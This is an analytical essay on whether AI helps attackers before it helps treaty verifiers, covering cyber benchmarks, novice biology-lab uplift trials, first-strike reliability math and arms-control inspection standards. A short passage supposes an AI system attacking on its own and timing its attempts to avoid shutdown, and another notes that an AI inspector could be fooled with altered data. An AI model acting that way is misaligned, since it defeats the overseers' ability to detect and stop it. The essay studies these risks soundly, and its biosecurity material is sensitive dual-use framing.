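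Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to write exploits for flaws, and the practical gain in finding flaws is much less clear.

At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations securing their software, so the increase may come from more searching rather than a better model. On curl, a widely used program that people and earlier AI tools had already examined closely, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that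 Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. Both save people time checking the results.

The number of recorded flaws can rise without a rise in attacks. The count does not measure how many flaws attackers used, how many victims each one had or how much damage followed. Defenders found many of these flaws first, and attackers cannot use a flaw on systems that have been patched against it. But if attackers exploited a constant share of recorded flaws, doubling the number recorded would still double the number exploited.

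More people may also be attempting attacks. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that AI lets people carry out attacks without the skill they used to need. People who spend years learning a profession usually absorb its ethics too, but someone who relies on AI for the same ability may not. If twice as many people attack with the same success rate, the number of successful attacks doubles. The essay goes too far in treating small open models as equal to the best ones, because the AI Security Institute found the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, though that still gives defenders little time to prepare.

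### The attacker's advantages

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collects nine reasons scholars have given for thinking attackers have the advantage in computer conflict, and nine that favour defenders. It does not predict which side AI will help more overall. The table compares the nine attacker advantages with the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

| Attackers' advantage | What limits it | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
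|---|---|---|
| They need only one success | Failures can expose their methods | Supported: the espionage group got into a few of about 30 targets |
| They choose whom to strike | Some goals require one particular target | Partly supported: the group spread its effort, but each cyber range has a fixed target |
| They choose when to strike | An attack may have to coincide with a crisis or invasion | Little evidence |
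| They choose their goals | Defenders know their own systems better | Little evidence: each range sets the goal in advance |
| Their targets are easy to find | More attacks make the attackers easier to find too | The limit applied: sustained activity exposed the espionage group |
| Defence requires reliability | Attackers' errors can reveal their intentions and tools | Partly supported: invented credentials did not stop the campaign |
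| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Organisations can approve some actions in advance | Little evidence |
| Many systems repeat the same weakness | Defenders can vary their designs | Unclear: counts of flaws do not show how many systems share each one |
| Many systems depend on one component | AI could help defenders find such dependencies | Little evidence |

The evidence is strongest for the claim that one success is enough. The cyber ranges add less support than they appear to, because failed attempts have no consequences. On The Last Ones, no defender responds and the agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The 97% chance of success in ten runs therefore applies only to a network that nobody is watching, or to an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed.

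Defenders need reliability partly because their mistakes can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded airlines. A defender has to repair flaws without interrupting services that people depend on, while an attacker can usually tolerate a tool that crashes. The invented credentials in the espionage campaign are an example of errors an attacker can tolerate, but they don't show how a defender would have fared with the same model. AI might also make defenders' work easier, for example by testing updates before anyone installs them.

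### Frequent small harm and catastrophe

Most of this evidence concerns thefts, frauds and intrusions, where each success adds to the damage and benefits the attacker even if other attempts fail. A catastrophe may instead require several attacks to succeed together.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes a hypothetical attacker who wants to cause havoc in one area and attacks the police station, a nearby dam, the electric grid and the fire department at the same time. If each attack independently has a 30% chance of success, the attacker has a 76% chance of disabling at least one of the four, but only a 0.8% chance of disabling all of them. For an even chance of disabling all four, each attack would have to succeed about 84% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded that rate on Zero Energy, but no published test shows that it could do so against real services with people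 defending them.

The historical record of damage from cyberattacks is mixed. Many scholars argue that the effects have mostly been small and reversible, and cyberattacks played a fairly limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview also pointed out that no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, which matched it on several benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because they were writing within about two months of that release. In 2017, however, the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, programs that spread by themselves from one computer to the next, each did damage across many countries.

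One success can cause very large harm if many systems share the same weakness. In 2021, researchers found such a flaw in Log4j, a piece of software used inside many other programs. If an AI found a comparable flaw in only 1 of every 10,000 searches, and each search cost $100, each discovery would cost $1 million on average, which a state or a large criminal group could afford. The attacker would still have to exploit the flaw on a large scale before defenders fixed it, and cause damage that the defenders could not quickly undo.

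## Attacks that need high reliability themselves

Some of the most destructive attacks would need a tool that rarely fails. A group building a weapon has to complete a series of steps in order, and a state trying to disarm a nuclear rival has to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons at once. If most catastrophic attacks are like this, attackers have to wait for reliable AI just as treaty partners do, and the coordination lag shrinks or disappears. This is the most serious objection to the claim that AI becomes usable for harm before it becomes usable for coordination.

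### Chains of steps

Suppose an attack has ten steps and a group using AI completes each one with 80% probability. If the group gets one try at each step, its chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or 11%.

A second try at each step makes the whole chain much more likely to succeed. The group then fails a step only if both tries fail, which happens 4% of the time if the tries are independent. Each step succeeds 96% of the time, so the chain has a 0.96^10, or about 66%, chance of success. A third try raises the chain's chance of success to 92%.

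But a second try helps only if the group knows that the first one failed. If every step seems to go well and the group learns only from the end result that something went wrong, it has to repeat the whole chain. Two full runs give it a 20% chance of success, and it would need ten full runs, or a hundred tries at single steps, to reach 68%. With feedback after each step, it needs at most twenty tries to do about as well.

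The second try also has to differ from the first. If an AI repeats the same wrong instruction, the chance of completing the chain stays at 11%, however quickly the group notices the failure.

### Biological attacks

Laboratory work is a chain of this kind, and researchers have tested in several trials whether AI helps novices complete it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, selected at random, could use the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and the internet, while the others had only the internet. The models' safety filters were off, and everyone could attempt each task as often as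 they liked.

AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

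The trial is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records, who expected about 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also tended to get further before failing, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

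One of the models in the trial, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions, according to METR (2026). A common explanation for the gap between the model's score and the novices' results is that novices lack *tacit knowledge*, the know-how gained by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the chats and notebooks from a DNA assembly task and found that bad advice was also to blame. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, 33 used the right ones in their last attempt, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

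Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate may be too high, since people who followed bad advice may also have been less skilled. But models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well show a larger effect.

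A smaller trial shows where a multi-step task can fail. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten novices to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, in three stages that each depended on the one before. Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. Five of the six failures came in the second stage. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, and an attacker could not count on such help.

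Other trials have settled little. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence that AI helped. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial in which novices only wrote plans, and the result was not statistically significant.

AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology problems. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

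Success on such problems does not guarantee a design that works. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested whether AI agents could operate specialised design software. The agents often could, but most were inconsistent, and more biological detail in the instructions did not reliably help. A group without the expertise to check a design would discover an error only in the laboratory or afterwards.

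How soon an attacker learns of a failure varies greatly between stages. A novice can see within days that cells have died, but a mistake in choosing materials may not show until later work fails. Unlike an attacker, participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues had a fully equipped laboratory and exact criteria for success, and they did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. The final stage gives the least feedback, because an attacker cannot learn whether a weapon would cause an epidemic without releasing it.

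Some of these barriers may weaken. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that novices can learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. But they think learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. An AI that could reliably diagnose such failures would help an attacker more than one that explains standard techniques.

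Automation could also bring faster feedback. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-o4-mini-high, now an old model, wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that AI agents could let a wider range of people use biological design software, and that experts can use agents to test and improve far more designs than before. Experts need less help from AI, but the laboratory trials recruited only novices, so they cannot show how much experts would gain.

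### A disarming first strike

In a disarming first strike, a state tries to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the strike destroys each with 95% probability. Five survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. The attacker needs a 99.3% success rate per launcher for an even chance of destroying them all, and 99.9% for a 90% chance. A verifier that had to judge 100 sites without a mistake would need the same success rates per site.

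Aiming two warheads at each launcher would raise the chance of destroying all 100 to 78%, but only if the two fail independently. If the attacker has the wrong location for a launcher, both warheads will miss it.

The survivors matter because *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that even a low probability of one weapon surviving and hitting back could be enough to deter an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large the prize must be before a strike is worth the risk:

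*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *V* is the value of a successful strike, *I* its cost, *D* the damage from retaliation and *π* the probability of success. This is the earlier break-even condition for an attacker who faces a penalty, solved for *V* instead of *π*. If the strike costs little and has a 0.6% chance of success, success must be worth about 168 times the damage from retaliation. At 78%, it must still be worth more than a quarter of that damage, which could include the loss of several cities.

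Lieber and Press (2016) think an effective disarming strike had become impossible for either superpower by the mid-1960s, because there were too many targets and missile guidance was too poor. They argue that better accuracy and sensors have since made arsenals more vulnerable. AI could continue that trend by combining data from satellites, sonar and other sensors to narrow down where a launcher or submarine might be.

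In a 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani explained why they doubt that this would be enough. The attacker has to find every submarine at once with "zero margin for error", and one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. The defender can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoy launchers or playing recordings of submarines underwater. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States sometimes tracked Soviet submarines well, but never well enough for a disarming strike.

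An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to help, but the American command system alone has more than 150 components. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case a nuclear attack destroys the country, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

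A leader would also have to believe the strike would work without being able to rehearse it on the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI's claim to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The rival would be feeding the AI false data, and the president's advisers would want to check its reasoning. An AI for planning a disarming strike therefore needs much the same reliability, robustness and auditability as a verifier, although only one government has to trust it.

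One objection is that the attacker may not need to destroy everything. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that missile defence can stop some of the surviving weapons, and argues that disarming strikes have been infeasible because of cost, not physics. In the 100-launcher example, if each launcher carries one missile and defences stop 80% of surviving missiles, the chance that none gets through rises from 0.6% to 37%. Winter-Levy replies that a defence against North Korea's missiles alone might cost the United States $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and that decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors.

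Rapid progress in AI could also leave defenders too little time to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that America began building the first of its new class of missile submarines in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and that the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI found a way to track them, changing the design could take years. Nets and decoys would take far less time, but they protect launchers on land.

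### Detection and retaliation

Computer attacks allow more retries than a nuclear strike does, but a failed try can expose the attacker. In the table, which uses the ten-step example again, the attacker can retry each step without limit, but each failed try has some chance of ending the operation.

| Chance that a failed try ends the operation | Overall success if each try works 80% of the time | Overall success if each try works 50% of the time |
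|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% | 39% |
| 50% | 31% | 2% |
| 100% | 11% | 0.1% |

If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a failed attempt ends the operation with probability *d*, an attacker who keeps trying completes the step with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). The table shows this probability to the tenth power, which is the chance of completing ten steps. Where nobody is watching, both tools succeed eventually. Reliability matters far more where half of all failures lead to exposure, because the better tool is then about eighteen times as likely to succeed.

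Alongside the nine advantages of attackers, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists nine for defenders. Five of them make exposure more likely or more costly:

- Attackers must get past every defence. An intruder may have to evade a firewall, antivirus software and a system that looks for unusual behaviour, and one misstep can end the attack.
- Defenders can observe almost anything on their own networks.
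- Defenders can use as much computing power there as they can afford. An attacker who runs a large AI model on the victim's machines, or sends it data from them, risks discovery.
- Attacks take time, often because one stage has to finish before the next can start.
- Defenders outnumber attackers and share what they learn, so a technique that one target discovers may soon stop working on others.

Defenders have two more advantages that limit what an intruder can achieve. They control the layout of their networks and may cut off an intruder's access just when it is needed. They can also limit the damage with backups, manual controls and paper ballots. Defenders' last two advantages are that attackers lack legitimacy and that attacks risk escalation. Criminals may face arrest, and a state that attacks another's power grid may face bombing.

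AI could erode some of these advantages. Faster attacks would give defenders less warning, although a campaign can only move as fast as its slowest stage. Organisations that replace human operators with AI may also lose the ability to run their systems by hand. However, the perfect scores on the hardest cyber range came from an unmonitored network. If each step of a 32-step attack carried a 5% chance of detection, even an agent that never failed a step would finish undetected only 19% of the time.

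### Attackers who accept failure

The threat of punishment deters only attackers who expect and care about it. A suicidal group may not care, and a state that acts through a criminal gang may not expect anyone to prove its role. For such attackers, the penalty in the break-even formula is close to zero, so a low success rate is again enough to make an attack worthwhile. Hackers have attacked hospitals, an American fuel pipeline and nuclear facilities despite the risk of retaliation.

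Desperation also lowers the threshold. The first-strike formula assumes that a state that waits stays safe. If its leader expects to lose *W* by waiting, a strike looks worthwhile when

*π* > (*D* + *I* − *W*) / (*V* + *D*)

If retaliation would do 99 times as much damage as the prize is worth, and the strike itself adds little further loss, a leader who feels safe needs a 99% chance of success to justify striking. If waiting seems likely to do half as much damage as retaliation would, the threshold falls to about 50%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of mental work) lacks the restraint of a nuclear standoff, because the loser could not strike back and waiting would not prevent a catastrophe.

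Accepting failure does not make an attack more likely to work. A suicidal group with one try at each of ten steps still has only an 11% chance of succeeding, and it may not live to try again. But if twenty such groups tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 90%. The real figure could be much lower, since groups that rely on the same AI model may all get the same wrong advice.

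Prison would not deter an AI system acting on its own, and many copies of it could make attempts at once, but its developers could still shut it down after a failure. A system that took this risk into account might wait until it was very likely to succeed, while a reckless one would probably fail early and give people some warning. Which kind is more likely depends on the system's goals and how well it judges its own abilities.

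### Which catastrophic uses tolerate failure

Whether a catastrophic use of AI can tolerate failure depends mainly on whether the attacker can fix a failure before it matters and how much the attacker loses from it.

| Catastrophic use | Can the attacker repair failures? | Cost of a failure | Does it tolerate failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw that many computer systems share | Yes, by testing on a private copy of the software | Little, until the attack begins | Yes |
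| Separate attempts by many reckless groups | Sometimes | One group's attempt; the others can continue | Yes, for the groups taken together |
| Biological attack by one group | In some laboratory stages, but not after release | Time and materials, and possibly discovery | Only in the stages with quick feedback |
| Simultaneous attacks on several essential services | Rarely, once the attack begins | Surprise, and perhaps retaliation | No, if all must fail together |
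| Disabling a rival's nuclear command system | Not on the real target | Possibly nuclear war | No |
| Disarming first strike | No | Nuclear retaliation | No |
| Attack by an AI system on its own | Depends on the attack | Possible shutdown | Only if the system can survive or ignore discovery |

Only a state could realistically attempt the two nuclear uses, while criminals and small groups could attempt several of the others. The coordination lag is therefore likely to be longest for dangers from small groups. For a disarming strike, the lag may be zero, or even negative, if verifiers become dependable before AI can find every submarine.

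## How accurate treaty verification has to be

Governments have argued since the 1950s about how dependable a verifier has to be, and they have often settled for far less than perfection. Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026), which calls this a fragile political choice. Agreements with inspectors are a better test of the claim that a verifier must be right nearly every time, because their negotiators had to decide how much checking was enough.

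### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit some of the sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered up to three visits a year. The U.S. State Department cable *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18* told American negotiators that Washington would accept seven if the two sides could agree on procedures.

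*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on lessons from arms control for AI, argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces an earlier American figure of 20 inspections to the idea of inspecting 20% of unidentified events. The Kennedy administration later treated eight to ten inspections as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy would have considered six or even five.

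The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* records that William Foster, who ran the U.S. arms control agency, told CIA director John McCone to expect 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union with such a system. Intelligence might explain as many as half of them. Foster's staff thought the Soviet Union could probably get away with one or a few tests if they were small enough, but not with a meaningful series.

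A series of tests is harder to hide than a single test, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose instruments record 45 unidentified events, inspectors choose which to visit at random, and they always recognise a test site. The table compares one hidden test with six because McCone noted that one new type of bomb would need six or eight tests to become a weapon of even limited effectiveness.

| Hidden tests | Chance of finding at least one with 3 visits | With 7 visits |
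|---|---|---|
| 1 among 45 events | 7% | 16% |
| 6 among 45 events | 36% | 66% |
| 1 among 23 events, after intelligence explains the rest | 13% | 30% |
| 6 among 23 events, after intelligence explains the rest | 62% | 92% |

Even with seven visits, inspectors would probably miss a single test. Three visits with good intelligence would be almost as likely to detect a series of tests as seven without it, so the system's accuracy depended only partly on the number of visits, which the two governments disagreed about. The table also leaves out explosions too small for the instruments to detect. Foster estimated that these could be as large as one kiloton in granite and 10 to 20 kilotons in tuff, a softer rock.

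Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections in July. The treaty signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that omitting underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. The negotiators had limited the ban to suit the checks they could agree on. The drawback was that both superpowers kept testing underground, and Burr and Montford say these tests became routine.

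More accurate instruments might have narrowed the dispute, but they would not have removed all opposition. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing in order to stay ahead. Khrushchev regarded more than three visits as spying and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

### The atomic agency's working numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to define "enough" in numbers that its nuclear inspectors can use. Its basic unit is the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The table lists these amounts, the agency's estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components, and the detection times in the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary.

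| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from most compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

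The first goal is less strict than it looks. By the agency's estimates, a state that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the components weeks before the next one. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly, so a weapon may take longer to build than they suggest.

The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives 90% as the "high" probability of detecting a diversion and 20% as the "low" one. The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50%. Inspectors use these levels to decide how many items to check. Suppose a store has 100 containers and a state would have to tamper with ten of them to collect a significant quantity. Checking 20 containers at random gives a 90% chance of picking at least one of the ten, while checking two gives 19%. The chance of detection is lower if inspectors might miss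 the tampering in a container they check.

The agency is much stricter about false alarms than about missed detections, because inspectors have to investigate every apparent loss. In 2001 it usually set the false alarm rate at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. With a 90% detection level and a 1% false alarm rate, the agency accepts a 10% miss rate, ten times the false alarm rate.

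Low detection rates also add up when a violation lasts, because the inspector gets many chances to find it, just as an attacker benefits from many tries. If each monthly check has an independent 20% chance of exposing a secret programme, the chance of exposing it within a year is 93%.

These figures apply to material and facilities that a state has declared. Baker found that an earlier version of the IAEA's system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. A 90% detection rate at declared sites was of little use against a government that built its programme elsewhere. The strongest later systems, both the IAEA's and those for other nuclear treaties, have had no known major failures, but they have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Even if a system caught all three attempts it faced, its true detection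 rate could be as low as 37%, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American officials argued for decades about how to describe a good enough standard of verification. Allan Krass's *Verification*, a 1985 book written at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, connects the two main terms to different military doctrines. People who spoke of "adequate" verification in the 1960s and 1970s generally believed that small changes in huge arsenals made no difference. Those who demanded "effective" verification under President Ronald Reagan saw value in even a slight advantage.

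The older view allowed treaties without inspectors. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that the SALT II agreement on long-range weapons relied largely on national technical means, chiefly satellites and other equipment that each side operated itself. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that this approach had failed to deter Soviet violations and that many of them mattered militarily. Its leading example was the SS-25, a new intercontinental missile.

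In practice, the stricter term, "effective verification", came to have a fairly modest meaning. During the Senate's debate on the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* explained that the president meant the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. According to the SIPRI book, Krass had already concluded from almost 40 years of experience that this was the only workable standard of adequacy.

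The two camps could therefore accept the same test and disagree about which violations were significant, which greatly affects how accurate a verifier needs to be. Suppose each illegal missile has an independent 2% chance of being discovered in a year. A state that hides ten has an 18% chance of exposure, and one that hides 200 has a 98% chance. If only 200 would change the military balance, a system that misses 98% of individual missiles is good enough. This result depends on the discoveries being independent, since a state that keeps all 200 in one tunnel may hide them as easily as ten.

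### How much detection deters cheating

A verifier can also prevent violations by making them a bad bet. Suppose a state gains *b* if it cheats undetected and loses *d* if inspectors catch it, compared with complying. If the probability of detection is *q*, cheating brings an average return of (1 − *q*)*b* − *qd*. This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

*q* > *b*/(*b* + *d*)

| Loss if caught, relative to the gain from cheating | Detection probability needed |
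|---|---|
| 4 times the gain | 20% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| One ninth of the gain | 90% |
| One ninety-ninth of the gain | 99% |

If a state would lose four times as much from being caught (*d*) as it would gain from cheating (*b*), even the IAEA's "low" detection level is enough to deter it. The IAEA expects better detection to deter more but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". Nobody can measure *b* or *d* directly, and *d* depends on whether other states would actually punish a violation.

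The condition comes from the theory of *inspection games*, which mathematicians began applying to arms control in the 1960s. In the simplest version, an inspector decides whether to make a costly visit and a state decides whether to cheat. If the inspector always visits, the state complies and the visits waste money, but if the inspector stops visiting, the state cheats. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random, and the inspector visits just often enough to make cheating and complying equally attractive to the state. When *d* is four times *b*, this requires a 20% chance of detection, so an inspector who recognises 80% of violations on a visit has to visit 25% of the time.

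How often the state cheats depends on the inspector's costs. Let a visit cost *k*, let *r* be the chance that a visit exposes a violation, and let *H* be the harm that exposure prevents. The inspector is indifferent between visiting and staying away when the state cheats with probability *k*/(*rH*). If *H* is 100 times *k* and *r* is 80%, the state cheats 1.25% of the time. In this equilibrium, harsher punishment would reduce how often the inspector visits but not how often the state cheats. An inspector who can commit in advance to visiting slightly more than 25% of the time does better, because the state then has no reason to cheat. This is one advantage of writing inspections into a treaty.

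A yearly quota also lets a state cheat freely until January if the inspector uses every visit by June. Under its 1963 proposal, the United States would have had seven days to decide whether to inspect each event after the Soviet Union supplied its last data, so it could not have waited until December to choose the seven most suspicious. It would have had to keep visits in reserve and leave some suspicious events uninspected.

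Deterring a partner from cheating is also easier than convincing a nervous state that deterrence has worked. By the relying state's formula, a state that would lose 99 times what it stands to gain can accept an 80% miss rate only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 1.2%. It has to believe that its partner fears getting caught, and that belief depends as much on intelligence and experience as on the verifier.

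### Why most alarms can be false

When violations are rare, most alarms are false even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a verifier examines 1,000 events, one of which is a violation. If it detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent events, it will raise an average of 0.9 genuine alarms and about ten false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be genuine.

Better detection would hardly help, since even a verifier that caught every violation would raise the share of genuine alarms only to 9%. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%, less than a tenth of the IAEA's example figure. If each alarm leads straight to an accusation, then by this measure a verifier has to be almost perfect.

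The IAEA avoids false accusations by treating an alarm as the start of an inquiry. It calls an inconsistency in the records a *discrepancy*, and its inspectors look for an innocent explanation before they conclude that material is missing. If a second, independent check were as accurate as the first, 89% of the cases that failed both would be genuine violations, but the two checks together would catch only 81% of violations. On-site inspections had the same purpose in 1963. If one of 45 unidentified events was a test, an accusation based on seismic data alone would have been wrong 44 times out of 45.

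Repeated false accusations damage a treaty in several ways. An honest state that faces ten a year has reason to leave if each one costs it more than a tenth of the treaty's annual benefit. Its accusers may stop taking alarms seriously, including the real one. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less to lose by cheating. If a complying state suffers the loss *d* with probability *f*, the detection rate needed to deter it rises to

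*q* > (*b* + *fd*)/(*b* + *d*)

When *d* is four times *b*, a 10% chance of wrongful punishment raises the required detection rate from 20% to 28%, and a 50% chance raises it to 60%.

### The price of access

Investigating an alarm usually requires more access, which the inspected state may fear more than the accusation. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this a main reason arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, the access that shows whether a rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. An agreement is possible only if one side will allow at least as much access as the other needs. In 1963 the Americans might have accepted as few as five visits, but the Soviets would not allow more than three.

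The problem is worst where banned and permitted work share a building. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are visible to satellites and have no civilian use, with biotechnology, where a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector checking what the fermenter produces will also learn trade secrets. Daley places AI data centers between the two. The data centers are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and military programmes.

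Daley adds in an August 2026 essay that better AI analysis strengthens both sides of this trade-off. If the United States and China agreed to declare and monitor every AI training run above a set amount of computing, software that was better at spotting undeclared runs would also be better at inferring other things from the same data, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. The monitored state would also have to consider what future software might extract from records its rival had kept.

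A state that fears such inferences hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then cite this doubt to demand more access. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach. Daley measures neither effect, so the essay shows that this could happen but not how often it would. Cryptographic methods that reveal only whether a rule was kept would weaken the effect, and Daley mentions research that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has shown that this works for a whole treaty against a determined government, which could also combine the official data with its own intelligence.

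Baker is more hopeful that secrecy concerns can be overcome. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are. The strongest inspection systems also grew out of weaker ones, which let governments get used to inspectors when less was at stake. Baker's optimism depends on engineers first developing ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data on them.

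### Planning for the worst case

Someone can always imagine a way to cheat that a verifier would miss. During the test-ban debates, the favourite example was exploding a bomb inside a huge underground cavity to muffle the shock. The muffling effect was real, but a cheater would have needed suitable rock, a great deal of digging and a way to hide the other signs of a test. Opponents of a ban assumed that a cheater would manage all of this, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of exposure. In an introductory note to Krass's book, another writer observes that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable.

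Panda and McKeon warned in September 2026 that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. They acknowledge that this gets harder as the stakes rise, because governments struggle to dismiss even very unlikely disasters. American planners, for example, never quite stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. In AI, the dominant scenarios are a superintelligence escaping control and a rival reaching a decisive threshold first.

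The deterrence formula supports this advice. If evasion reduces the cheater's payoff by *e*, whether or not it succeeds, the detection rate needed falls to (*b* − *e*)/(*b* + *d*). With *d* four times *b*, an evasion method that uses up half the gain lowers the required rate from 20% to 10%. Designers who demand the same accuracy against every method therefore ask for too much against the difficult ones. They need higher accuracy against the easy ones, which a cheater will look for. Digging a cavity takes years, whereas altering a data file to fool an AI inspector might take an afternoon.

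### When near-perfection is necessary

Governments have built treaties and inspection systems around detection rates far below 99%, usually because a violation would have to be large to matter, would take a long time and would leave the other side able to respond. This record weakens the claim that a verifier must be almost perfect.

An AI agreement may lack those conditions. If a secret training run could give its owner a lasting lead, the gain from cheating would be enormous, and punishment might come too late to do the cheater much harm. When the gain from cheating is 99 times the loss from being caught, deterrence requires a 99% detection rate. Daley similarly argues that detecting a run after its owner has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. In the proposal, Daley assumes that neither side expects a small lead to last, and acknowledges that a leader who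 did expect this would have little reason to accept monitoring.

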